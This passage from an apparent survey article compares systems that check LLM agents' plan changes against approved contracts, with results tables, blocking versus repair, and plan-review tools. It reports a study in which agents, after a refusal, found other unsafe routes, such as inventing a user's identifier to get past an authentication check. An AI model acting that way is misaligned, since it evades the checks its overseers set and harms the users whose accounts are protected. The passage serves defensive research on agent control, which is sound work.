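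Their experiment used 48 pairs of cases. Both members of a pair had the same contract, starting state and tools, but one contained a legitimate change of plan and the other a violation. The researchers compared the full system with five simpler controls. All six let every legitimate case finish, and they differed on the 48 violations:

| Control | Violations accepted | Cases that reached a forbidden state |
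|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | 44 | 33 |
| Permitted actions and resources for each subgoal | 39 | 33 |
| Stated purpose, checked at each step | 39 | 33 |
| Final state only | 11 | 33, all detected afterwards |
| All remaining sequences, with the history | 11 | 0 |
| Full contract | 0 | 0 |

Checking the sequences against the history was enough to prevent every forbidden state. It missed 11 violations: five uses of extra resources, five outdated witnesses and one combination of subgoals without the required evidence. The full system stopped 38 of the 48 violations before the agent had any protected effect.

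These results show that the software works as defined. They provide little evidence about actual agents, because Zhu and Wang wrote the plan changes themselves, although half of the scenarios take their structure from public benchmarks. They also ran 32 cases through the tool-calling code of two such benchmarks and got the same decisions, again without a language model. The experiment does not show how often a good repair would fall outside a contract that someone wrote before the failure. For a person who has to answer the resulting questions, that rate probably matters more than the number of violations caught.

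#### Incremental and complete checks

The system rechecks only the path from the changed subgoal up to the root. Zhu and Wang call rechecking the whole plan after each change a "strong baseline" and say it may be the better choice for small plans. Both approaches can give the same guarantee. An incremental check can help when the witness shows which sequences, conditions and obligations a change affects, but Zhu and Wang don't claim it is always faster.

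The median time to check a change was 84 microseconds on an Apple M4 Max. This speed depends on short lists of sequences, because the checker goes through all of them. It accepts at most 256 sequences per subgoal, each with at most 64 effects. The upgrade has only 24 sequences, but two unordered tasks with five different effects each can interleave in 252 ways, and one more effect in either task raises that to 462, over the limit. The checker would then return "indeterminate" and the agent would have to wait. Larger plans would need a more compact representation, such as the finite automata that can express approvals.

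### Blocking and repairing

When a checker rejects a step, the agent still needs another way to complete the task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safe behaviour in agents. It found no system that responds to a violation by replacing part of the plan with a new section that satisfies the rules. One system, Agent-C, replaces a single forbidden action with a permitted one. The others block the action or abandon the task.

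While the model is writing a tool call, Agent-C excludes any continuation that would break a rule about the order of actions, so the model produces a permitted call instead. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%.

Blocking worked much worse in a study of agents that handled customer transactions. The software blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. After a refusal, they often found another unsafe route, for example by inventing a user's identifier to get past an authentication check. Dantas and colleagues stress that this finding comes from a single study and needs replication. Still, it suggests a problem with judging one action at a time, because the model improvises a new plan after each refusal while the software checks only the next step.

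The survey's main search ended in May 2026, before the contract system appeared. That system checks whole changes of plan, but it too relies on the agent to propose them. HTN repair programs such as SHOPFixer can search for a replacement themselves because they have a method library.

### Plans in plain text

Waypoint, the tool that Felder and colleagues built for reviewing coding plans, keeps the plan as text but gives assumptions, decisions and acceptance criteria their own entries. After the agent has written the code, the developer can check the plan against evidence of what the agent did and look for departures, but the tool does not stop a departure while it is happening.

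In a test with 16 developers, Felder and colleagues compared Waypoint with the planning modes of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. With Waypoint, more of the developers' changes concerned what the software should do and how to verify it, and fewer concerned how the plan was presented. The developers felt more in control but took longer. Agents then implemented all 32 accepted plans, and the researchers checked the results against the commitments that developers had added. Unlike a general score for following the plan, this check can trace a particular commitment from the review to the code.

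The four systems approximate different formal criteria:

| System | What the person approves | What the system compares with it | Who decides | Nearest formal criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Wang | a structured contract | every sequence that a changed plan allows | a program | plan inclusion over the whole history, with a side-effect profile |
| DRIFT | a request in plain text | each tool call, by way of a list that a model wrote | a program for expected calls, a model for most others | membership in one expected sequence; no formal criterion for deviations |
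| Laboratory agent | wells, method, volume and budget | each submission | a program | a finite automaton that counts injections |
| Waypoint | structured text with acceptance criteria | the finished code | the developer | a test of the goal |

None of them uses derivation through methods, because none has a method library. Unlike the task BackUp, the sentence "back up the database" has no definite set of refinements that a program could check a repair against.

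Plain text also doesn't record which action belongs to which step. *From Plan to Action* used rules to recognise its phases, and the resulting labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two human annotators on 320 actions. But the same four phases recur in every bug fix, so one set of rules was enough. A plan for a single upgrade would need its own rules. Without them, a checker can't tell whether a second copy is a retry of the backup or part of something else.

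Another option is to translate the text into a formal model. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a standard planning language. The syntax was valid in 96.1% of the translations, but the meaning was right in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2%. Newer models may do much better. Still, a checker working from a wrong translation can approve a plan that breaks the user's actual rule, without any sign of the error.

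Zhu and Wang ask the user to approve the translation, but this helps only if the user can read it. A contract with dozens of permitted sequences is harder to review than the sentence it replaces, and reviewers already skim plans written in ordinary language. The laboratory's limits are easier to read because they fit on one approval card. For the upgrade, a similar card might list three rules: the backup must finish before the upgrade starts, customer records must stay in the building, and the system may make at most three attempts at each task. A program can check all three if someone has labelled the tool calls that copy, upgrade or send data.
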